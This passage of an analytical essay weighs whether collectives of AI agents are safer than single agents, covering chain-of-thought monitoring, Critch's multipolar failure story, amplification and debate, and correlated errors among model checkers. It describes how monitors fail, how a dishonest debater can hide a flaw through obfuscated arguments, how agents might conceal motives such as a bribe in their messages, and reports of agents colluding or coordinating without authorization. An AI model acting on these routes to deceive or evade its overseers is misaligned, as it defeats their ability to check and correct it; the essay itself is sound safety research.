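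Defenders of readable networks can reply that imperfect evidence is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. In March 2026 OpenAI also found that its models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when they knew it was being monitored. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that heavier training on results alone could make reasoning harder to monitor. The system card for OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models.

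Translating a model's internal activity into words might help, though *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) finds a familiar weakness in one such method. Developers score each translation by how well they can reconstruct the activity from it, and a translation can score well without being a true explanation.

A collective does have one advantage here. If its agents can communicate only in text, overseers can alter a message and see whether the receiver behaves differently, as Jia and Mu did with single steps of reasoning. Overseers can then establish how one agent's message affected another, but not why the first agent sent it. If the hospital's buying agent recommends a supplier because of a bribe but cites its low prices, the record will include the prices, which may be accurate, but not the bribe.

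### Harm that no agent intends

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, argues that a disaster need not have a single culprit. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells a story about a "production web" of automated companies.

1. Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, and soon let it manage the staff directly. Those that automate less fall behind.
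2. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other in materials, construction and robots, until they can operate without anything from outside.
3. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
4. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only keep them content.
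5. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, but they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run out.

In another version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in a third the banks keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, writing as tkgilbert, says roles and market structure explain such outcomes better than particular firms' choices do.

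In a simple example of this pressure, two companies each have an AI chief executive that consults the board every week. If both keep the weekly review, each earns 10. If only one drops it, that company acts faster and earns 14, while the other earns 4. If both drop it, each earns 7. Each company does better without the review whatever its rival does, since 14 is more than 10 and 7 is more than 4. Both therefore drop it and end up with less money and less control than they had, even though neither chief executive disobeyed its board.

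Several commenters objected that an AI that really served its shareholders would warn the board about the approaching disaster and work hard to secure food and water. They concluded that the AIs in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way. Critch answered that the boards themselves would order their AIs to stop consulting them, and that alignment is a matter of degree. A score of 0.9999 is close to perfect, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if small faults accumulate and nobody corrects them. Another reviewer, who otherwise admired the piece, objected that real economies are less efficient than those in the story, that large firms can stay inefficient for years, and that customers can revolt.

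Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | When it occurs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it | Two cars pull over to opposite sides and block an ambulance |
| Conflict | Agents' goals partly differ, and they miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Fishing fleets each take more until the stock collapses |
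| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete or to check each other | Pricing programs keep fuel expensive |

The two companies that dropped their board reviews are an example of conflict. Hammond and colleagues stress that making each agent serve its owner faithfully cannot prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. In a benchmark they describe, groups of AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced of the fifteen models, the shared resource survived only 54 per cent of the time.

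The researchers ran their own test of miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian rule to pull left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment shows how two competent agents can fail together, but not how often this happens, because the researchers gave the agents conflicting rules. Both tests also used models that are now old. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication to reduce miscoordination, as it should, but they note that greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse.

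Supporters of collective systems can answer that unitary agents would face the same problems. If ten companies each release a single powerful agent, those ten agents will compete. Critch's story is therefore an argument against unchecked competition. It applies most strongly to the market proposals of Miller, Drexler and Peterson and to any patchwork AGI that forms without a plan, and much less to an open agency that one company's board runs for a single project. Miller, Drexler and Peterson can point out that Critch recommends both giving agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and changing the rules to reduce competitive pressure. Market institutions are meant to do the second. Hammond and colleagues also say that they left out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so their catalogue of risks cannot by itself show that groups are worse.

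### Whether less agency means more safety

In a comment on Ngo's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked what Ngo meant by "safer". Ngo replied that the main arguments for danger rely on an AI having certain properties, such as agency, unbounded goals, opacity and the ability to improve itself. He considered a system safer if it had these properties to a lesser degree, because the arguments would apply to it less. He admitted that a little less agency might make a system more dangerous, or might make no difference until agency fell below some threshold.

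Dai uses "safe" differently, to mean likely to lead to a good long-term future, and he thinks very few designs are safe in this sense. Advanced AI can go wrong in many separate ways, so preventing one leaves the others. Some safe designs may even be highly agentic. He worries less about extinction than about humanity surviving with corrupted values, or its values shaping only a small part of the future. This could happen even if every AI did what its user intended.

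Ngo answered that most arguments about the future are wrong, and that an argument deserves even moderate belief only after people have examined its assumptions at length. He thought few of Dai's many scenarios had received that scrutiny, and that the well-developed arguments made the others seem more credible than they were. He suggested that someone living a thousand years ago might have been just as sure that the future depended on progress in "metatheology". Dai replied that he was extending a clear trend, in which civilisation's capacity to harm itself has grown with its power, as the world wars and nuclear weapons showed. Superhuman AI, he argued, would be more powerful than anything before it.

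How much safety is gained by reducing agency depends on the size of the other dangers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there are five independent routes to disaster, one of which is excessive agency, and each has a 20 per cent chance of occurring. The total risk is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 per cent, and removing the danger from agency lowers it only to 59 per cent. Now suppose the other four routes have a 2 per cent chance each. The total is then 26 per cent, and removing the danger from agency lowers it to 8 per cent. Reducing agency helps in both cases, as Ngo says, but it produces a system that anyone would call safe only in the second. Ngo's reply works if the other dangers are small. His point about weak arguments gives a reason to doubt those dangers but doesn't show that they are absent.

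### What would count for each side

A fair test would follow Ngo in comparing a group with a single agent of equal ability, with the same training and the same work. Most developers still test agents alone, and Hammond and colleagues call for tests of how agents behave together. OpenAI has published some of its tests that track how much a model's reasoning reveals, and researchers could adapt them to messages between agents.

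| Question | Favours the sceptics | Favours collective systems |
|---|---|---|
| Do copies act as one? | Separating the memories and permissions of copies makes no difference to how much harm gets through | Each added separation lets overseers stop more harm |
| Do messages reveal enough? | Auditors who read every message miss planted faults as often as those who see only the results | Auditors catch many more faults from the messages, including when agents are under pressure to be brief |
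| Do loyal agents cause joint harm? | Agents that each pass their own safety tests still ruin shared resources under realistic rules | Affordable rules prevent this, and keep doing so as the agents improve |

The dispute between Ngo and Dai is harder to settle by experiment, because the outcomes Dai fears may take a long time to appear. But they agree on one favourable result. Ngo expects AI systems to do most of the work of making AI safe, and Dai accepts that an AGI able to do that work safely, at or above human level, would be a success in itself. If a collective system achieved this and an equally capable single agent did not, the collective would be safer by both men's standards.

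## Can hard problems be split into parts that people can check?

Kaplan's network, Drexler's open agency and the proposed agent economies all divide large jobs among many agents. Newell and Simon explained when dividing a problem shortens the search for an answer, but not whether it lets people check the answer. People can judge a job too big for anyone to follow if they can judge each piece and if sound pieces make a sound whole. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, developed the purest version of this idea.

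### A tree of questions

Suppose a city official has to choose between two designs for a transit system. The question is too large for her to answer alone, so she asks assistants which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. The assistant working on cost asks others about construction, maintenance and disruption, and one of them asks someone else to find comparable projects. Each person reads a few short answers, combines them into one and sends it to whoever asked the question.

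Christiano calls an idealised version of this process *HCH*, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person gets a question and a fixed time to answer it, say one hour. They may put subquestions to copies of themselves, who each get an hour and may do the same. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, and there are six levels below the first person, the process involves 1,111,111 people. Together they spend about 555 working years on the question, but each person works for at most an hour, and another person could check that work.

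A single person who thought about the question for 555 years would also split it into subproblems and work through them one at a time, but they would keep everything they learned along the way, including hunches they could not explain. A person in the tree knows only what is in the written questions and answers. HCH therefore works only if people can convey the understanding that a hard problem requires in short messages.

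### Training a model to replace the tree

Since nobody can assemble a million copies of an official, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) replaces the assistants with copies of an AI model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines *amplification* as the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model. Developers train the model to imitate the answers that the person and the model produce together, then repeat the process. The training has four parts, which run at the same time.

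1. The person answers sample questions by putting subquestions to copies of the model. The system records every subquestion and every answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict what the person would ask next and how the person would combine the answers.
3. This second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model learns to give those answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

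At first the model answers at random, so the person works alone and can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer these, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns too. Dividing the questions into parts need not be efficient, because even if ten copies working together do only a little better than one, the model still has something better to imitate. The person also supplies the values, for instance by deciding how much construction noise a faster commute is worth.

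Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks. One is like working out where a card ends up after 40 identical shuffles of a 64-card deck. The solver can first find where the card is after 20 shuffles, and then where a card in that position goes after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide each task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

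However, a hand-written program split the tasks in these tests, because the researchers already knew how to split each one. They say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems. Accuracy also fell slightly at each level of the tree, since a hard answer is right only if the several easier answers it depends on are right.

The finished model also answers alone. Christiano and colleagues note that it may solve a task quite differently from how the person divided it. People can check the pieces used to train it, but those pieces don't show how it later reaches its answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore considers a version in which the person, helped by the current model, also inspects the model periodically during training.

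### Judges who saw one step each

The non-profit research group Ought (2020) tested whether people can evaluate an argument in pieces. It called the general idea *factored cognition*. Its experiments used no AI. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

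Each judge saw only part of the argument and did not see the review itself. One judge might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and if their combined estimate for any step was too low, the main claim counted as false.

Ought analysed 49 arguments with two levels. The method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69 per cent of the time. Judges who saw the claim without any argument were right 55 per cent of the time under the same scoring. This is some evidence that people can catch a bad argument by checking its parts. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, and with other settings the method's accuracy fell as low as 55 per cent. Judges also disagreed widely about the same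 steps.

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations came from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quotation did. In Simon's terms, the review was not nearly decomposable, because the meaning of one phrase depended on sentences scattered through the text. Judges also failed to notice missing evidence, which is hard to spot when they see only one step.

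Ought planned deeper trees and longer texts, but later turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. Ought had listed several repairs that it had not yet tried, such as letting rebuttals include explanations, so the results do not show that the approach failed. A plausible reason for the move to Elicit is the amount of human work required, since the two-level arguments took 1,552 human judgements and the outcome still depended on the settings.

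### How small errors add up

Suppose an answer has 100 parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of being right, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the parts are right is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Checking or repeating the parts can recover much of the lost accuracy.

| Method | Chance that a given part is wrong | Chance that all 100 are right |
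|---|---:|---:|
| No checking | 1% | 37% |
| A reviewer finds and fixes nine errors in ten | 0.1% | 90% |
| Majority of three independent answers | 0.03% | 97% |
| Majority of three, when half of each agent's errors are shared by all three | 0.5% | 60% |

Repetition recovers far less when agents make the same mistakes, and how often they do so is an empirical question in its own right.

The same arithmetic accounts for part of Ought's result. Its arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If a claim passed only when the judges accepted every step, and they accepted each sound step 81 per cent of the time, about 41 per cent of true claims would pass, close to the 42 per cent that did. Under this rule, true claims with longer arguments would pass less often unless the judges got better at assessing each step.

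A reliable test of the finished answer helps even more, because people can discard a failed attempt without finding the faulty part. If 37 per cent of attempts succeed and the test never passes a wrong answer, five independent attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and ten give 99 per cent. Some work also tolerates errors. A maintenance estimate that is 2 per cent too high will seldom change which transit design is better, though one false step can invalidate a mathematical proof.

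### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The errors so far have been accidental, but someone who wants to mislead can choose how to divide the question. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that this is a serious problem when they tested *debate*, a related method in which two sides argue for different answers and a person judges. Each round narrows the debate to one disputed subclaim, until the claim is small enough for the judge to decide. In their tests, people debated physics problems.

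A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest debater could not locate. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has found. An honest debater uses a standard test to show that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without doing part of the work of factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument, but the arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

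The dishonest debater can keep splitting each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and only one is false. Each looks 99.9 per cent likely to be true, and a judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding the false one. An honest debater's argument may be just as long, and the honest debater may also be unable to guarantee every step. The judge then sees two similar arguments, each with an opponent who says there must be a mistake somewhere.

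The problem carries over to amplification, because the person may divide a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer reliably. Each answer can look reasonable even when together they lead to a false conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or if its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps were wrong. For example, if a false conclusion required errors in at least a tenth of the steps, checking 50 steps at random would find an error 99.5 per cent of the time. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments of either kind.

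One reply is to make both sides write out their whole arguments at the start, so that each can quote the other's unsupported steps. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Theorists have since designed debate rules under which an honest side can win without much more computation than a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the steps do not change the conclusion. Neither method handles long arguments in which one false step can change the conclusion.

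### When several agents beat one

Experiments with AI agents give more direct evidence about which tasks divide well, though they measure how often agents succeed, not whether people can check their work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks. The agents in a group either worked separately, debated each other, took direction from a coordinator, or had both a coordinator and direct contact with each other. Each group had the same total number of reasoning rounds available as the single agent.

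| Task | Success of one agent | Success of the best group | Relative change, best group | Relative change, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
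| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The groups did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average across all tasks and kinds of group, but the results differed greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's filings while another followed regulatory news and a third assessed its operations, and the coordinator needed only their findings. In Minecraft, a game in which players make objects from materials, a single agent built a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it. A group gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its allowance on messages. Each step also depended on the one before, so the agents had little to do in parallel.

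Groups tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Today's models are much stronger than the newest ones in the comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they probably need less help with the same tasks, though they may still gain from dividing harder ones. The software and administration results are less certain than the others because they come from only 20 problems per configuration.

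*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a film's director, then that person's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The single agent and the groups had the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the pieces of text a model writes while reasoning. With a limit of 1,000, the single agent averaged 41.8 per cent and the groups between 33.3 and 38.8 per cent. At 10,000, the single agent scored 42.6 per cent and the best groups 42.3 per cent.

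Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that the agents in a group write from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much information one variable contains about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, so an ideal reader of C does at least as well as an ideal reader of M. The loss is small if a short summary contains everything the next agent needs, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

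The inequality doesn't guarantee that a real model uses all the information it is given. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the words in the material with random ones, a group that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent. With unaltered material, one such group correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, although the single agent correctly answered 124 that the group got wrong. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that start with different information, or a task too large for one agent to take in.

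These studies are weaker evidence against amplification than they may seem. Christiano and colleagues' proposal requires many copies to do better than one copy, even if they use far more resources, while both studies held resources equal. A developer might also accept somewhat worse performance in return for work that people can check. The Minecraft results suggest how much worse performance could be when a task has to be done in sequence.

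### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

In September 2026, a group of AI agents solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shown it could. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

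OpenAI's staff made the largest divisions of the work. They assigned some groups of agents to versions of the problem that required proving that flows always stay smooth, and others to versions that required disproving it. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the other groups. Agents within each group communicated with one another.

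Nobody could have checked that work piece by piece. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, and reading one a minute would take 45,000 hours, or more than 22 working years. The proof is trustworthy because another OpenAI model spent 17 hours writing it out and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. An obfuscated argument cannot pass such a check, however long it is. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the problem they meant to solve, but that takes far less work than reading the proof.

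The run shows that thousands of agents can work on one very hard problem. It doesn't show that they did better than a few agents with the same resources would have, because OpenAI reports no such comparison. The software developer Simon Willison estimates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its attempted problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The agents may have had help with the approach. Scientific American reports that the proof used a method similar to one used by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who were already working on the problem. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted the method after learning of their progress, while OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen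 their work.

No tool can check a choice between transit designs the way Lean checks a proof. Software can add up the costs, but it cannot verify that a shorter commute for one district is worth more noise in another, and the city may need ten years to learn whether the forecasts were right. Much of the work that people would want to supervise is like this. Even in mathematics, Lean checks only the proof, so it would not reveal whether an agent had broken into another computer while looking for one. OpenAI relied on separate monitoring and isolation to guard against that.

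### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would use questions that require judgement but have answers the experimenters already know, such as which of two completed transit projects ran further over budget. An AI system would divide each question and answer the parts, and one group of people would judge the parts without seeing the whole question. In half the cases, developers would have trained the system to argue for the wrong answer as persuasively as it could. A second group would get the whole question, with the same AI help and total time.

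The most informative measurement would be how accuracy changes as questions get larger. Ought hoped that trees with five levels would be more reliable than trees with two, but never tested this. If people who judge parts keep rejecting dishonest answers as the trees grow from ten steps to a thousand, and do better than people who see everything, then hard problems of that kind can be split into parts that people can check. If they accept more dishonest answers with each added level, splitting is safe only for short arguments and for work that a machine can verify.

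## Do agents catch each other's errors or share them?

Even when a job divides well, a person or agent has to notice when part of it is wrong. Kaplan's network relies on voters for this, Drexler's open agency relies on critics, and the proposed agent economies rely on AI overseers that decide which agents lose their bonds. A second agent helps only if it is right about something the first got wrong, so all these checks are less useful the more often agents make the same mistakes.

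### The jury theorem

The mathematical argument for using many checkers dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. *Condorcet's jury theorem* applies when every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and members make errors independently. A larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If each member is wrong more often than right, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right.

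Suppose three AI agents check a hospital's orders for fraud, and each misses 10 per cent of the fraudulent ones. If their errors are independent, exactly two agents miss the same fraudulent order in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7 per cent of cases, and all three miss it in 0.1³ = 0.1 per cent. A majority vote therefore passes 2.8 per cent of fraudulent orders.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of the frauds come with a forged delivery note that fools all three agents. Each agent still misses 10 per cent of all frauds if it misses about 5.3 per cent of the others, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10.

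| | Independent errors | Forged note in 5% of frauds |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent misses the fraud | 10% | 10% |
| The majority misses it | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three miss it | 0.1% | 5.0% |

The hospital could not discover the difference by testing each agent alone. The common cause makes the majority wrong twice as often, but it makes all the agents fifty times as likely to fail together. It therefore does the most damage to a system in which any one agent can block an order, which looked almost perfect when the errors were independent. Such a system also blocks many honest orders. If each agent independently objects to 10 per cent of them, the system will block 27 per cent.

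Adding more agents of the same kind hardly helps. A majority of nine would still miss 5.0 per cent of the frauds, because the forged notes would fool all nine. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, accept that larger groups are more reliable, but argue that the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. They also see a tension between the premises that voters are independent and that they are competent. The forged notes illustrate this. The agents err independently and are usually right on the other frauds, but every agent is always wrong on the forged ones, so the theorem does not justify adding more agents.

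### How alike models' mistakes are

A hospital might buy its three agents from three companies and hope that they make different mistakes. To test this hope, researchers first have to allow for agreement that comes from accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, are both right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that removes this chance agreement:

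similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results matched on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

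They also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, so a checker is likely to pass a mistake it would have made itself. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of a more accurate Llama model's.

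*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar agreement in much larger sets of answers. It compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent expected by chance. Some wrong options are probably more tempting than others, which would raise agreement among people too. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

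These models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. Based on how often each pair of models failed together, Chen had estimated only 2.3 per cent. Chen's explanation is that some questions cause every model to fail at once. The forged notes example has the same structure and shows how looking only at pairs can mislead. A few of the 17 may not be real failures, because a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

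Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. But when Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. Someone checking a business plan or a diagnosis has no list of options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often checkers would fail together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

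*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. Kohli measured 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, the three agents facing forged notes have a correlation of 0.47 and are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, while its best member alone was right on 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and chose many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. But in a separate test whose answers were fixed in advance, the nine models' votes were still worth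 only two independent ones.

Shared errors also appear in less familiar subjects and between different kinds of AI. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems to four models. All four gave the wrong answer to the same 172. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when the researchers told them to avoid two of that model's suspected weaknesses. Shared training could explain this, but so could inconsistent marking by the human raters who supplied the answer key.

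### Whether people make different mistakes

People seem to differ from each other more than models do. Kohli estimated that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

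Both comparisons probably make people look better than they should. Kohli drew the ten people's answers at random from everyone's pooled responses, so the estimate leaves out any habits that particular groups share. The figure for human forecasters comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions.

A more serious limitation is that these studies compare people only with people and models only with models. A person who checks an AI system needs to make different mistakes from it. It may be risky to assume this will always be true, since language models may pick up common misconceptions from the human writing they learn from. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

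A checker with different errors also has to be accurate enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers miss the same fault. If they miss a share *p*₁ and *p*₂ of faults, and their errors have a correlation ρ, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose the first checker is a model that misses 10 per cent of faults, and the hospital is choosing a second checker.

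| Second checker | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another model | 10% | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| A person with independent errors | 40% | 0 | 4.0% |
| A person with slightly correlated errors | 40% | 0.1 | 5.5% |

A person who misses four times as many faults can therefore be the better second checker, but only if their errors are almost unrelated to the model's. The hospital cannot determine which of these rows applies to it from studies that measure only how errors correlate among people, or only how they correlate among models.

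### How groups of agents fail

In the tests so far, each model answered alone. The agents in most working systems can see each other's answers, which gives them a chance to correct mistakes but also to copy them. If the second and third agents in the hospital adopt the first one's verdict, the majority misses 10 per cent of the frauds, as many as a single agent would, while appearing unanimous.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large study of such failures. It covered 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44 per cent came from the design of the system, such as unclear instructions. Another 32 per cent came from poor coordination between agents, and about 24 per cent from missing or inadequate checks. Better instructions and checks brought gains of up to 15.6 per cent but left many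 failures in place.

The percentages depend heavily on where researchers look. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected problems that developers had reported on GitHub, a website for sharing software, and 63 per cent of them fit none of Cemri and colleagues' 14 types. Neither collection shows how common each failure is across all multi-agent systems.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions among AI agents on subjects that included medicine, finance and programming. The agents more often failed by settling on an answer too early or not recovering from an error than through isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures began only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Some groups ignored dissent or suppressed a minority answer that was correct. Because all 3,211 discussions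 failed, the study can show how discussion goes wrong but not whether it does more harm than good.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which groups of agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. In one group, the agents criticised each other's forecasts, and a correct minority view disappeared as they moved towards agreement. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but the second shows how a lack of evidence early in a chain can look like a conclusion by the time it reaches the last agent.

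Small errors can also grow as agents repeatedly reuse earlier text, according to 2026 research cited in *MASIF* (2026). *MASIF* proposes looking for such errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. This is sensible, because a group that reached the right answer may have been lucky that an error did not spread.

Research on larger populations also suggests that agents share errors. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which agents changed their answers when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident. In other experiments, populations developed strong shared biases even though the agents had none individually, so testing each agent before it joined would not have revealed them. Lee and colleagues argue that nobody has yet built a full society of AI agents, with separate objectives, common rules, real autonomy and large scale,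 so these results come from simpler settings.

Human teams suffer from conformity too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests that AI groups often fail in the same ways as human teams, though some of these failures may be more common among AI agents. It also notes that updating one model can change how the whole group behaves, so a group that passed its tests may need retesting after an update.

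### Agents that stay silent

In the cases so far, the agents failed to notice a fault. In *collusion*, an agent notices the fault but cooperates with the others anyway, against the purpose of the system or its overseers. Three agents again protect the hospital less than one would expect, but making them more accurate would not solve the problem.

AI agents running simulated firms have divided markets among themselves, as in the experiment with automatic fines described earlier. Lee and colleagues report that agents can do this without being told to collude. But those agents stood to profit, so the experiments are weaker evidence of whether an inspector would cover for a colleague when it had nothing to gain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents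 coordinated in ways nobody had authorized.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

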